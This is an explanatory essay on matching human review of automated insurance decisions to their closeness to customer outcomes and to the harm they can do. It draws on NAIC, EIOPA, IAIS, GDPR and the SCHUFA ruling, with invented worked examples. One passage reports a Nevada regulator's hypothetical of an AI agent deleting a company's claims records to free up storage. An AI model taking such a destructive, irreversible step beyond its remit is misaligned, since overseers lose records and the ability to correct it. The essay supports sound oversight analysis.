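# How much human review automated insurance decisions need, judged by their effect on customers

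## How insurers automate decisions and where people review them

Insurers automate decisions by using statistical models and fixed rules to set prices, accept or refuse applicants, and pay or deny claims, all of which employees once did by hand. Sometimes a model's output takes effect immediately. In other cases an employee reviews it before it affects the customer, or checks a share of the results later. Review costs money and slows the service down, so insurers have to choose where to use it. A common principle is that review should be stricter the more directly an output determines what happens to a customer, and the more harm a mistake would do.

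### Pricing, underwriting and claims

Under an insurance policy, the customer pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses. To set the premium, the insurer first estimates how often similar customers will make claims and how large those claims will be. EIOPA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021), a report by an expert group at the European Union's insurance supervisor, describes how insurers then add commissions, salaries and taxes, and how some adjust the result to competitors' prices and to personal details that have little to do with risk. For instance, a price elasticity model estimates how much a customer would pay before going elsewhere, so two drivers with the same risk can end up with different premiums because one of them rarely shops around.

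Underwriting is the decision whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. The insurer may accept or refuse the applicant, exclude some risks from the cover, or place the applicant in a cheaper or more expensive tier. Models can also flag unusual applications or choose which properties an inspector should visit.

Claims handling begins when a customer reports a loss. Traditionally, an employee called an adjuster checks whether the policy covers it, works out the cost, looks for signs of fraud, and then decides whether to pay in full, in part or not at all. Models now do parts of this job, such as sorting claims onto fast and slow tracks and scoring them for fraud. They can also estimate repair costs from photographs and past data, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a topic page from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators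 work together.

An adverse decision is one that leaves the customer worse off. In pricing that means a higher premium, whether at the first quote or at renewal. In underwriting it means a refusal, an exclusion or a place in a dearer tier; in claims, a denial or a reduced payment. An adverse decision can be perfectly correct. An insurer that refuses to pay for a staged crash has made one. US regulators have a similar-sounding term with a much narrower meaning: in the September 2026 draft of NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a questionnaire for examining insurers, an "Adverse Consumer Outcome" is only a decision that harms the consumer in breach of insurance standards. (Earlier versions of the questionnaire bore the name AI Systems Evaluation Tool, as Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) notes.)

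### What the model does and what the person does

The NAIC draft distinguishes three roles for a system. In supportive use, the system gives a person information without suggesting what to do, such as a one-page summary of a long claim file for an adjuster. In augmented use, it recommends a decision, such as that an underwriter refuse an application. In automated use, no person intervenes. For example, the system accepts an online application, and nobody at the insurer reads the application or the acceptance. When the whole process from application or claim to final result is automated, insurers call it straight-through processing.

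The draft labels both augmented and automated uses "direct consumer impact" when their output can produce a final result for a consumer, such as a premium, a refusal of cover or a denied claim.

These roles apply to individual steps in a process, and one product may perform several steps. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) gives the example of Voltaire, which sells software for claims letters. An adjuster supplies the insurer's position on a claim and the reasons for it, the software drafts the letter, and the insurer's staff review the draft before it goes out. The software automates the drafting but not the decision on coverage. The person who runs Voltaire wrote the article and has an interest in presenting the product as low-risk, but the distinction is sound, and anyone who classifies the product as a whole will miss it.

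An automated system has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, and a "human on the loop" if decisions take effect automatically while a person monitors them and can intervene. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), who write about AI oversight in general, discuss both terms alongside "human-in-command", which usually means that people keep control over whether and how to use a system.

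A human in the loop must approve an automated decision before it takes effect, but may not examine it carefully. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

### One motor customer, from quote to claim

The customer Ruth Keller and all her figures are invented. She lives in a city, drives a six-year-old hatchback, and uses an insurer's website to get a quote for comprehensive cover, which pays for damage to her own car as well as to other people's.

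A price model produces the quote. It is a generalized linear model, a standard statistical technique; in this version it multiplies a base figure by a factor for each thing the insurer knows about the driver. The base is 0.05 claims a year. Ruth's city address multiplies it by 1.5 and her clean record by 0.8:

0.05 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.06 claims a year

The insurer expects Ruth's claims to cost it €300 a year, based on an average of €5,000 a claim. It adds €150 for overheads and taxes, takes off €10 after comparing itself with competitors, and shows her a price of €440.

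When Ruth clicks to buy, the eligibility rules run. This insurer refuses cars with racing modifications and sends anyone with more than two accidents in three years to an underwriter. Neither rule applies to Ruth, so her policy arrives by email within a minute.

Seven months later, somebody dents the back of Ruth's parked car and drives off. She reports the damage through the insurer's app and uploads four photographs. The insurer's software first gives the claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, which is higher the more the claim resembles past frauds. Claims above 70 go to an investigator, and Ruth's scores 12. The software then uses the photographs to estimate that a new bumper and rear light will cost €1,850. The insurer pays at once if the policy covers the loss, the fraud score is under 30 and the estimate is under €2,000. Otherwise, an employee takes over. Ruth's claim meets all three conditions,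 so that evening she receives €1,550, the estimate minus her €300 excess (the part of any loss that she bears herself).

Then the garage takes the bumper off and finds a bent steel beam behind it. The bill is €2,900. With a correct estimate Ruth would have received €2,600, so she is €1,050 short. The decision was adverse, but it looked like good service when she received it. The low estimate also kept the claim under the €2,000 limit, above which an adjuster would have handled it and might have caught the mistake.

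Her premium is also wrong. Suppose the insurer calculated the city factor from old data and the correct figure is now 1.2. Her expected cost is then €240 instead of €300, so she pays €60 a year too much, as does every other city driver with the same profile. An employee reviewing Ruth's quote would see nothing wrong with it, because the model applied the factors exactly as the insurer had set them.

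Depending on its value, the fraud score can contribute to an automated decision or refer the claim to a person. The score of 12 helped the claim qualify for a payment that no employee saw, whereas a score of 80 would have sent it to an investigator to decide what to do.

Every system Ruth dealt with was either a fixed rule or what insurers call predictive AI, which scores, ranks or classifies. Generative AI, which writes and summarizes, and agentic AI, which works through a series of steps and takes actions, are newer to insurance. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told US regulators that agentic systems were mostly in early pilots (NAIC, 2026). Imsirovic worried that one error in these systems can trigger others and spread through a workflow before a person can step in. Ruth's claim is a small example of this, though it involved nothing more advanced than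 a photo model and a payment rule.

### Five points at which people can review

People can review automated decisions in two ways. In case-level review, a person examines one customer's decision. In model-level review, people test and approve the model and its overall results. Insurers could use both at points between Ruth's quote and payment.

**Before the model is released.** Staff can test a model before it affects any customer. EIOPA wants experts to search a pricing model's factors for proxies, meaning harmless-looking data that stand in for a characteristic insurers may not lawfully use, such as ethnic origin. It also advises insurers to build in guardrails, which limit how far a system can change or make a decision before an employee checks it. In the report's sample division of duties, the management board approves high-impact systems and is kept informed about the rest. Testing at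 this stage could catch the error in Ruth's city factor. A comparison with recent claims would show that 1.5 is too high, and one correction would fix the price for everybody. Testers could also have asked what a photograph cannot show. However, approval covers only the system as it was when approved. Imsirovic pointed out that an insurer can keep the same model and materially change the risk by giving it better tools or wider permissions.

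**Review before a decision takes effect** is known as having a human in the loop. EIOPA suggests that a person validate the system's output before it takes effect for claims above a certain size and for suspected fraud, which the insurer always has to prove. For pricing and underwriting, it suggests that the output can take effect immediately once staff have designed and tested the system, as long as the insurer analyses the results, keeps adequate records and gives customers a way to seek redress. Ruth's case partly supports this division. A check of her quote would have found nothing, while an adjuster might have found the beam, but the adjuster would have needed more than the same four photographs. Imsirovic's test for a meaningful review is whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result.

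**People can also review samples of decisions afterwards.** Suppose the insurer makes 5,000 automatic payments a month and has adjusters inspect 100 of the cars. If eight of those payments turn out too low, the insurer can estimate that its model underpays about 400 customers a month, which no single file would have shown. Ruth has only a one in fifty chance of being in the sample, however. If she isn't, she remains €1,050 short unless the insurer goes back through the other payments. Samples can also show how decisions affect particular groups, and EIOPA mentions metrics that track a system's effect on vulnerable customers.

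**When the customer objects.** Ruth can send in the garage's bill and ask for the difference. An employee then looks at her claim with better evidence than the model had. Complaints also help the insurer. EIOPA notes that customer feedback can show effects of a pricing system on individuals that totals conceal, and the NAIC draft includes a question on whether insurers identify and track complaints that result from AI systems. But a customer has to notice a problem before complaining. Ruth has a bill for the repair, but she knows nothing about the city factor and will probably never complain about it.

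Models become less accurate as conditions change from those in the data they were built on, which specialists call model drift. If carmakers start putting sensors into bumpers, for example, repair bills will gradually rise above the estimates made from photos, and an insurer that compares the two every month will see the gap widen. Monitoring is useful only if people act on the results. Imsirovic looked for evidence that the company had adjusted a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review, and considered a dashboard that never led to changes weak evidence. Ruth's insurer might cut its limit for automatic payment from €2,000 to €1,000. That would send the next claim like hers to an adjuster, along with many claims that the model had estimated correctly, and those customers would wait longer for their money.

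No insurer can afford all five reviews for every output, and some would be wasted. Imsirovic argued that controls should grow stronger as the stakes rise and as a system does more on its own. EIOPA likewise ties the level of human oversight to a system's potential impact, and allows an insurer to make up for lighter oversight with other safeguards, such as a model that staff can explain more easily. Both positions are reasonable, but neither is specific enough for Ruth's insurer to decide what to do about a €60 error in a premium or a €1,050 error in a repair. The insurer needs to know which of these reviews an output requires, given how close it is to the customer and how much harm an error would do.

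## How close a model's output is to the customer's outcome

Closeness to the outcome is how directly a model's output determines what happens to a customer, taking into account what people do with the output first. The price model was very close to Ruth Keller's outcome because it produced a quote of €440, nobody reviewed it, and she paid that amount. A forecast of how many storm claims the insurer will receive next winter is very far from her outcome. Most systems fall somewhere between, usually because an employee also influences the decision, and someone then has to judge how much of the result is due to the model. US insurance regulators and the EU's highest court have both addressed this problem, and they agree on the main point, that a model can be close to the outcome even when a person makes the final decision.

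### The US regulators' questionnaire

The NAIC's draft AI Risk Evaluation Supplement has four exhibits. A state regulator can send an insurer all four or only some, and can start with Exhibit A. There the insurer reports, for each area of its business from marketing and underwriting to fraud and catastrophe triage, how many models have direct consumer impact and how many materially affect its finances. Exhibit B covers governance, including what the board is told and how the insurer tests the systems it buys. In Exhibit C the insurer describes individual high-risk models, using its own criteria for "high-risk". Exhibit D covers data, with 25 rows that include aerial imagery, voice analysis and criminal convictions.

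Under the instructions to Exhibit A, the count of models with direct consumer impact includes augmented and automated uses and, by implication, excludes supportive ones. In NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, staff list the fuller definition, which refers to final outcomes, among the September changes. That definition de-emphasizes the label for internal tools that "do not determine or materially affect an outcome for a specific consumer". The rule and the definition can conflict, because a supportive tool may materially affect the outcome for a particular customer.

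For every high-risk model, the insurer also fills in a field headed "AI model type (automate, augment, support)". Exhibit B adds a question on how the insurer assesses "autonomy, reversibility, and reporting impact risk". This was a "suggested additional question" in the late 2025 version and a regular one by September 2026. The question about reversibility is useful because the three roles do not capture it. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, compared a chatbot that gives customers wrong information, which an employee can correct, with an agent that deletes the company's claims records to free up storage. Both systems act without waiting for a person, but the deletion would not be easy to reverse.

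For systems with direct consumer impact, insurers must also say whether there is a human in the loop, whether volumes are high, how staff find and fix errors, and whether the company cut jobs when it introduced the system. The question about jobs is a good one because if a team of ten adjusters becomes a team of five, each file gets less attention, but the written procedure will look the same.

### The dispute over what counts

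In its letter of 2 December, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, proposed edits to narrow the questionnaire. It asked regulators to leave out algorithms that "do not make autonomous decisions", arguing that these are not AI applications. It also asked them to cover only direct impacts, arguing that including indirect ones would bring in the AI embedded in common products and make the reporting unwieldy.

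Regulators refused the exclusion five days later. Amanda Theisen of Iowa replied that such systems influence decisions even if they might not make them, according to the minutes of 7 December 2025 in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Mary Block of Vermont agreed. Dan Bumpus of Virginia pointed out that the NAIC Model Bulletin, the regulators' existing guidance on AI, already defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy.

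The regulators had the better argument. Under ACLI's wording, an insurer could take a system off the list by having someone click "approve". A model that recommends 10,000 refusals a year would be out of scope even if the underwriters accepted every one.

ACLI's objection to indirect impacts is stronger. Nearly all software indirectly influences some decision, and a list that included the spelling checker in an adjuster's email would be of little use to a regulator. Jamie Walker of Texas accepted that a pilot should focus on direct risks, but noted that indirect ones can add up to a material risk. Weston Trexler of Idaho asked for examples of indirect risks, which the discussion lacked, but Miguel Romero of NAIC's staff suggested returning to the subject later to avoid a theoretical debate. Eric Ellsworth, who represents consumers at NAIC, then opposed any firm line between direct and indirect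 risks because a risk can move from one category to the other. Later in the meeting, the group settled on the "augment or automate" wording as its working test of directness.

ACLI asked regulators to delete "augment". InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test to evaluate insurers' use of AI* reports that regulators kept the word for the pilot to collect fuller information, and it is still in the September draft. The life insurers did win a concession on indirect impacts. The 2025 version had a question about systems that affect consumers "directly or indirectly", but the next version covers only direct impact.

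Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, piloted the questionnaire between March and September 2026. According to the August minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), some states built it into examinations they had already planned, others sent it out separately, and each could add or change questions. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool pilot request*, a law firm's advice to insurers, says some regulators were assuring companies that they would not use the pilot to check compliance.

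The September draft also has a wider scope, consistent with the broader pilot reported in Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. It has separate columns for generalized linear models, which regulators had earlier left out. NAIC describes these models as a machine-learning technique that, like any other, can discriminate unfairly. Ruth's price came from a model of this type. Including them makes sense if the concern is how close a model's output is to the customer's outcome, because a one-page formula can set a premium without human review, just as a neural network can. The separate columns do, however, allow a regulator who sees only linear models in the count to stop there.

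The September text was a draft. The NAIC planned to release a sixth version for comment in October and to consider a seventh for adoption at the national meeting in November 2026.

### Automated decisions in EU law

In the European Union, a customer's legal rights can depend on both closeness and harm. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of Ruth's application would plausibly meet that test, but the €60 a year she overpays probably would not, even though no person had any part in setting her price. Under the NAIC definition, her premium counts as direct consumer impact whatever the size of the error.

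Companies may still make such decisions if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data, which is important in life and health insurance. A motor insurer selling online will usually argue that the decision is necessary for the contract, but it is debatable whether automation is necessary when an underwriter could do the same work more slowly.

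The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an insurer might try to avoid the restriction by putting an employee at the end of the process. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalized in 2018. Under these guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. UK law has a similar test of "meaningful human involvement".

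The EU Court of Justice went further in its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A loan applicant who had been turned down by a lender asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weighting secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

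The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender does not know how the score works. The agency does know, but it would have no duty under these rules to explain it.

SCHUFA's defence resembles the exclusion that ACLI asked for, and it failed for much the same reason. The two regimes still set different thresholds, which is reasonable because their consequences differ. An insurer whose model falls under the NAIC label has to count it on a form, so the label can be broad. Article 22 restricts what companies may do, so the Court required that the third party rely strongly on the score for the article to apply.

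Insurers also buy scores for suspected fraud and for applicants' risk. The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning does not depend on lending. A vendor whose fraud score insurers nearly always follow may therefore be making automated decisions about people it has never dealt with. It would then need one of the exceptions, and customers could ask it for meaningful information about the logic involved.

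The vendor's legal position depends on how its clients use its score. Two insurers might buy the same score, and one might refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with a high score while the other telephones them and refuses 30. The first draws strongly on the score and the second probably does not, though the Court gave no percentage. The vendor cannot tell how strongly insurers draw on its score unless its contracts oblige them to report those figures. The ruling does not exempt the insurer either, because an insurer that turns the score into an automatic refusal is making an automated decision of its own.

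### A delay, a summary and a queue

Both approaches work tolerably well when the output is a price or points towards a refusal. Many outputs in a claims department do neither.

Suppose Ruth's fraud score had been 80 instead of 12, and her claim had gone to an investigator who took five weeks, found nothing and approved the payment in full. In NAIC's terms, the software would have automated the referral and a person would have decided the claim. It is unclear whether a five-week delay counts as a "final" outcome, because the definition gives examples such as denials and settlements, but the list is not exhaustive. Under Article 22, the answer would depend on how the delay affected the customer. Ruth would have to drive a dented car for a while, but someone waiting for disability payments might miss a rent payment.

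Treating the referral and the payment decision as separate steps clears up the confusion. Nobody intervened in the referral, so the score was as close to the delay as it could be. It was further from the payment decision because the investigator could weigh it against other evidence. The same score can therefore be closer to one result than to another.

It is harder to judge how close a summary is to the customer's outcome. In an invented example, a language model condenses a disability claimant's 300-page medical file to one page and leaves out a specialist's note that the claimant cannot sit for more than twenty minutes. The adjuster reads the page, concludes that the claimant could do a desk job, and denies the claim.

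The system suggested no decision, so it only supported the adjuster and, under the rule in Exhibit A, does not count as a model with direct consumer impact. NAIC's longer definition suggests, at least in spirit, that it should count, because the omission plainly affected the outcome for a specific consumer. Article 22 does not seem to apply, since a person weighed the evidence and decided. A lawyer might argue from SCHUFA that the adjuster drew strongly on the summary, but a summary with a missing fact is quite different from a score that lenders follow.

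Neither test addresses the problem, which is that the adjuster exercised real judgement on the wrong facts. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best came closer when he told regulators, according to the NAIC's August minutes, that claim summaries and extracts from medical records need meaningful review even though the system is only assisting. The insurer has to find out how often adjusters open the original file. The summary is a convenience if they read the original whenever it points towards a denial, but if they never open the file, they decide the claim without whatever the model left out.

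Queue-ordering models do not even describe the claim. After a storm, an insurer has 600 claims and a model that ranks them by urgency. Twenty adjusters handle three claims a day each:

20 × 3 = 60 claims a day

600 ÷ 60 = 10 working days until the last claim

After a much worse storm there are 6,000 claims. The model refuses none of them, but the customer at the bottom of the queue waits 100 working days, or nearly five months, perhaps with a hole in the roof. Exhibit A has a row for catastrophe triage, but an insurer would have to guess whether a place in a queue is a final outcome. Under Article 22, a five-month wait could well be a significant effect, though a ten-day wait would hardly be one.

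After both storms, the ranking alone determines who waits longest, so the model's output is equally close to the wait in each case. It is far from the amount the insurer eventually pays. The harm differs between the storms because the number of adjusters differs, and the model's documentation would not show that number.

### An agent that handles a whole claim

Under the NAIC's draft definition, an AI agent can move from one step to the next without waiting for a person. Insurers have mostly kept to pilots, but elsewhere agents are quickly gaining the ability to act. Imsirovic cited work by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England on more than 177,000 tools that developers built for agents. Over 16 months, the share of usage involving tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter to 65%. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from about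 46 to more than 1,200 in one year.

The invented agent below handles water damage for a home insurer. An adjuster approves every settlement.

| Step | What the agent does | Role | What it determines for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Finds the policy and shows the adjuster the relevant clauses | Supportive | Which clauses the adjuster is likely to read |
| Documents | Asks the customer for receipts and closes the claim after 14 days without them | Automated | Whether the claim goes any further |
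| Inspection | Chooses photographs over a visit | Automated | What evidence anyone will see |
| Amount | Recommends a settlement to the adjuster | Augmented | The amount, unless the adjuster changes it |
| Payment | Transfers the approved sum | Automated | When the money arrives |

The insurer could fairly give the model's type in Exhibit C as "augment", since a person approves the settlement, but that answer is right for only one row of the table. As Coverager warned, a single label for the whole product is not precise enough.

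Out of 1,000 claims, this agent closes 80 for missing receipts, including some from customers who sent receipts in a format it could not read. The other 920 go to an adjuster, who changes the amount in 46. The override rate, the share of a model's outputs that reviewers change, is 46 out of 920, or 5%. The insurer can truthfully report a human in the loop and an override rate of 5%, even though 80 customers received nothing and no employee looked at their claims.

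The inspection step is easier to overlook and may do more harm. When the agent accepts photographs instead of an in-person inspection, the adjuster who later approves the amount cannot see the damp behind the wall. The adjuster makes a real decision, but only on the evidence the agent passed on. Mistakes at this step may also be the hardest to reverse. An insurer can reopen a claim it closed by mistake, but it cannot inspect the damage once a builder has replastered the wall.

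A step can be automated without having much influence on the amount paid. The agent makes the payment without a person, but the adjuster has already set the sum, so the agent determines only the timing. The step would need far more attention if the agent could also choose the sum. Imsirovic recommended matching the level of approval to the action, because looking something up differs from changing a customer's cover or issuing a payment.

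Some agents choose their own sequence of steps, so a fixed table like this one can't cover them. The insurer can instead list everything the agent has permission to do, such as read a file, write to a customer, close a claim or send money, and classify each action by how close it is to a result for the customer. It also needs a log of which permissions the agent used on each claim, because otherwise nobody could tell afterwards which parts of a decision a person had seen.

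### Who signs, and how often they disagree

Insurers often describe oversight by naming the person responsible, such as a senior adjuster, a chief underwriter or a medical director. A senior title is some evidence that the person has the authority to change the output, but no evidence that they do. Imsirovic suggested that a company should be able to show an example in which somebody challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. Such an example is better evidence than a job title, but a large insurer makes so many decisions that even a very passive team will have one.

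A rate is better evidence than an example, though it needs care. A low override rate can mean that the model is nearly always right or that the reviewers are not really looking. It can also mean that reviewers reach the same conclusions by themselves, in which case the model has less influence than the figure implies. An insurer can separate these last two possibilities with a small experiment. It takes 200 claims with high fraud scores and splits them at random. Investigators see the score for 100 claims and work without it on the rest. Suppose they deny 60 of the claims when they see the score and 20 when they do not:

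60 − 20 = 40 extra denials per 100 claims

Here the score strongly influences the result, even if the investigators believe they decide independently. If they had denied 22 claims with the score and 20 without it, its influence would be small. The experiment does not show which denials were correct, and withholding the score may let some fraud through. On 100 claims, that risk seems acceptable in order to learn how the score affects decisions.

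Insurers also need to count overrides of adverse outputs separately. If reviewers change 5% of a model's recommendations, and every change reduces a payment, customers whose claims the model recommended refusing have gained nothing from the review. Summaries and rankings contain no recommendation to override, so insurers have to count something else, such as how often adjusters open the original file or handle a claim out of ranked order.

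The September draft of the NAIC questionnaire has a question about whether there is a human in the loop but none about how often that human changes the output. Regulators would learn more from a figure for how often this happens at each step, particularly if insurers had to update it. Suppose underwriters change 20% of a new model's recommendations in its first year and 2% in its third, with the same software and the same people signing off. The underwriters may trust the model more with good reason, or they may just be paying less attention. In either case, the system is now close to automated in practice, but the insurer still classifies it as "augment" on the form.

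## How the possible harm to customers is assessed

Closeness to the outcome shows how much of a result comes from the model, but not how much a mistake would harm the customer. The model that sets Ruth Keller's premium and one that automatically denies disability benefits could be equally close to the outcome, but an error in the first costs Ruth €60 a year, while an error in the second may leave somebody who cannot work unable to pay the rent. Insurers therefore have to assess possible harm separately, and supervisors in the EU, in the United States and internationally have published lists of what insurers should consider. All three lists include whether a person takes part in the decision, which seems sensible but can lead an insurer to remove that person.

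### EIOPA's two steps

Under EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), an insurer assesses the impact of each use of AI, then fits its controls, including human oversight, to that impact. EIOPA addressed the Opinion to national supervisors and describes it as guidance on existing insurance law, with no new requirements. The Opinion does not cover systems that the EU's AI Act prohibits or treats as high-risk, such as those that price life and health insurance. It does cover motor pricing and most claims handling and, on a plain reading, decisions on disability claims.

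It is unclear whether Ruth's price model, a generalized linear model, counts as an AI system. EIOPA uses the AI Act's definition, and European Commission guidelines exclude long-established methods such as linear and logistic regression from it. Generalized linear models are closely related to both. EIOPA did not settle whether such models count, but it pointed out that insurance law requires proportionate controls on mathematical models either way.

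For the impact assessment, EIOPA lists these criteria for customers:

| Criterion | How it applies to Ruth's insurer |
|---|---|
| Scale of data processing | The price model processes data on everyone who asks for a quote |
| Sensitivity of the data | Addresses and accident records, which are less sensitive than a disability insurer's medical files |
| Number of customers affected, including vulnerable ones | The wrong city factor affects every city driver |
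| How far the system can act autonomously | Quotes and small payments go out without an employee |
| Use with customers, or only for internal purposes | Customers see the quote, but not the forecast of winter storm claims |
| Possible harm to the individual, such as discrimination | The city factor could be a proxy for ethnic origin |
| Need for certain personal data to underwrite | The insurer may need the driver's age |
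| Importance of the cover for financial inclusion | A driver who cannot afford cover may be unable to get to work |
| Whether the law makes the cover compulsory | Drivers must have liability cover |

The insurer also considers effects on itself. EIOPA mentions activities critical to keeping the business running, the insurer's financial position, its legal obligations and its reputation. These effects can conflict with the effects on customers. For example, the €60 that Ruth overpays each year is income for her insurer.

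EIOPA gives the criteria no weights and sets no threshold for a high impact. Insurers can also do a simple assessment for uses where they expect little impact and a fuller one for the rest. This saves work, but the insurer has to guess the impact before deciding how carefully to assess it.

In the second step, the insurer chooses controls in six areas: fairness and ethics, data governance, record keeping, explainability, human oversight, and technical accuracy and security. EIOPA wants insurers to combine these controls and accepts that stronger controls in one area can make up for weaker ones in another. If a system has a low impact on customers and on the insurer, supervisors' expectations "would be very limited".

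### What EIOPA expects of human oversight

Most of EIOPA's guidance on human oversight is about how insurers organize it. Insurers should have effective internal controls throughout a system's life, and written policies should define who does what and how staff escalate problems. The board is responsible for the overall use of AI and must know enough about how the company uses it and the risks. Compliance and audit staff verify that the use is lawful, the data protection officer checks the processing of personal data, and the actuarial function controls the systems in its own area. Insurers may appoint an AI officer or committee. They may also outsource some oversight tasks, but they remain responsible for them.

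Staff should receive training that suits their roles. Their oversight should help identify and reduce bias, and the insurer should set up guardrails so that the system works as intended and respects customers' rights.

None of this requires a person to review any individual decision, so an insurer could do everything on the list and still deny claims automatically, although Article 22 of the GDPR might prohibit that. In 2021, EIOPA's expert group suggested that a person validate large claims and cases of suspected fraud. EIOPA left this suggestion out of the annex to the Opinion, where it reprinted the group's impact indicators, record-keeping examples and fairness metrics.

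EIOPA also lets insurers use human oversight to make up for a system they cannot fully explain, if no suitable alternative exists. Its examples are systems that process images, video or text, so the model that priced Ruth's repair from photographs could qualify. Whether the oversight works depends on what the reviewer can check. An adjuster who does not know how the software calculated €1,850 can still inspect the car and price the repair independently.

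Sébastien Commain wrote *BETTER FINANCE responds to EIOPA's Public Consultation on the Opinion on AI* on behalf of a federation that represents savers, investors and life insurance policyholders. Commain proposed that if an insurer cannot explain how a model produces an output, it should remain able to have a person process the same data and compare the results. This would reveal many errors in reading the photographs, but it would not reveal damage missing from them.

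According to EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), the authority considered detailed guidance on specific uses but chose to keep the Opinion general for now, partly because covering every use would take extensive resources. It acknowledged that general measures may not be detailed enough for some uses, so insurers could release systems without suitable controls. EIOPA plans more specific guidance where necessary. Two years after publishing the Opinion, it will look at how national supervisors apply it.

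### The American and international lists

The NAIC adopted its Model Bulletin, a text that each state can issue to its insurers, on 4 December 2023, according to *NAIC Model Bulletin on Use of AI by Insurers* (2023), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Mondaq's *The implications and scope of the NAIC model bulletin* reports that 24 states had adopted it by about May 2025. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance issued its version in March 2025 as *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance*.

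Under the Bulletin, controls should be in proportion to the insurer's own assessment of the risk to consumers. The insurer considers five factors:

- the nature of the decisions
- the type and degree of potential harm
- how far people take part in the final decision
- how well the affected consumer can understand the outcome
- how much the insurer relies on data and models from other companies

The Bulletin defines the degree of potential harm as the severity of the "adverse economic impact" of a decision that breaches insurance standards. These standards forbid inaccurate decisions as well as arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory ones, so Ruth's €1,050 shortfall would probably count. The limit to economic impact excludes more harm than the limit to breaches does. If a health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation and the patient pays for it, the harm is the price of the operation.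 But if the patient goes without, there may be no bill, and the pain is not counted because it is not an economic impact.

The five factors also leave out how many customers a system affects and how vulnerable those customers are. An insurer could consider both as part of the nature of the risk, but nothing in the list would prompt it to.

The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), lists the most criteria. The IAIS sets standards for its members, who come from more than 200 jurisdictions, but this paper only illustrates good practice. Like EIOPA's criteria, the paper's cover the number and type of customers, discrimination, financial inclusion and compulsory cover. Others concern the model, such as the quality of its data and whether it can recalibrate itself after the insurer has approved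 it.

IAIS also includes reversibility, which is missing from the NAIC's five factors and from the criteria in the main text of EIOPA's Opinion. It combines reversibility with redress in one criterion, which covers whether customers can find out how the system reached its decision, whether the outcome is easy to reverse, and whether an effective process exists for reversing it. Redress can succeed without undoing all the harm. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies a claimant disability benefits of €1,500 a month, and the claimant wins an appeal after seven months. The insurer pays the full €10,500 it owes, but if the claimant has lost their flat in the meantime, the payment does not get it back.

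An assessor can easily underestimate the risk of a document retrieval tool. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) gives document retrieval as an example of a use that carries less risk than determining claim payments. This is true of a tool that finds a customer's policy. But if a disability insurer's tool misses a specialist's report or produces an incomplete summary, the insurer can wrongly deny the claim.

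IAIS goes further than EIOPA on human oversight in some respects. It wants the people who oversee a system to be independent of its developers and trained to spot false, biased or unfair results. It also notes that oversight is limited because insurers buy many of their systems and often cannot see the code or the source of the training data. It therefore suggests adding mechanical checks on inputs and outputs, and "kill switches" that stop the system under conditions set in advance.

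### What oversight should be proportionate to

All three supervisors want proportionate controls, but EU law is ambiguous about what they should be proportionate to. Solvency II, the main EU directive on insurers' finances and governance, refers to the nature, scale and complexity of the insurer's operations, while the Insurance Distribution Directive refers to the nature of the product. EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (February 2025) used Solvency II's wording but applied it to the use of AI.

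The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), which represents national actuarial associations, questioned this in *EIOPA Consultation*, its response to the draft. It gave the example of a small insurer with limited operations whose claims system could materially affect policyholders' lives. This example raises the question of whether the controls should reflect the insurer's size or the system's impact.

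Controls based on an insurer's size can differ widely from those based on the effect on customers, as two hypothetical cases show. A mutual insurer with 20 employees covers 3,000 self-employed people against disability and uses software to recommend whose benefits to stop. Its size suggests light controls, but the effect on customers calls for some of the strictest. A large insurer uses a model to time renewal reminders for two million phone policies. Its size suggests strict controls, but the effect on customers calls for only light ones.

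Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, called the draft's proportionality criterion "vague and undefined". In *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025), it asked for different requirements for customer-facing and internal uses, for companies that build systems and those that only use them, and for generative AI and older machine learning. It also objected to the discrimination criterion, arguing that any system that affects customers could discriminate, so every such system would be classed as high-risk. This is a good argument against a yes-or-no test, but it is weaker if the insurer assesses how likely and how serious the discrimination would be. A pricing model with forty factors has far more room to discriminate than a rule that pays every baggage claim under €100.

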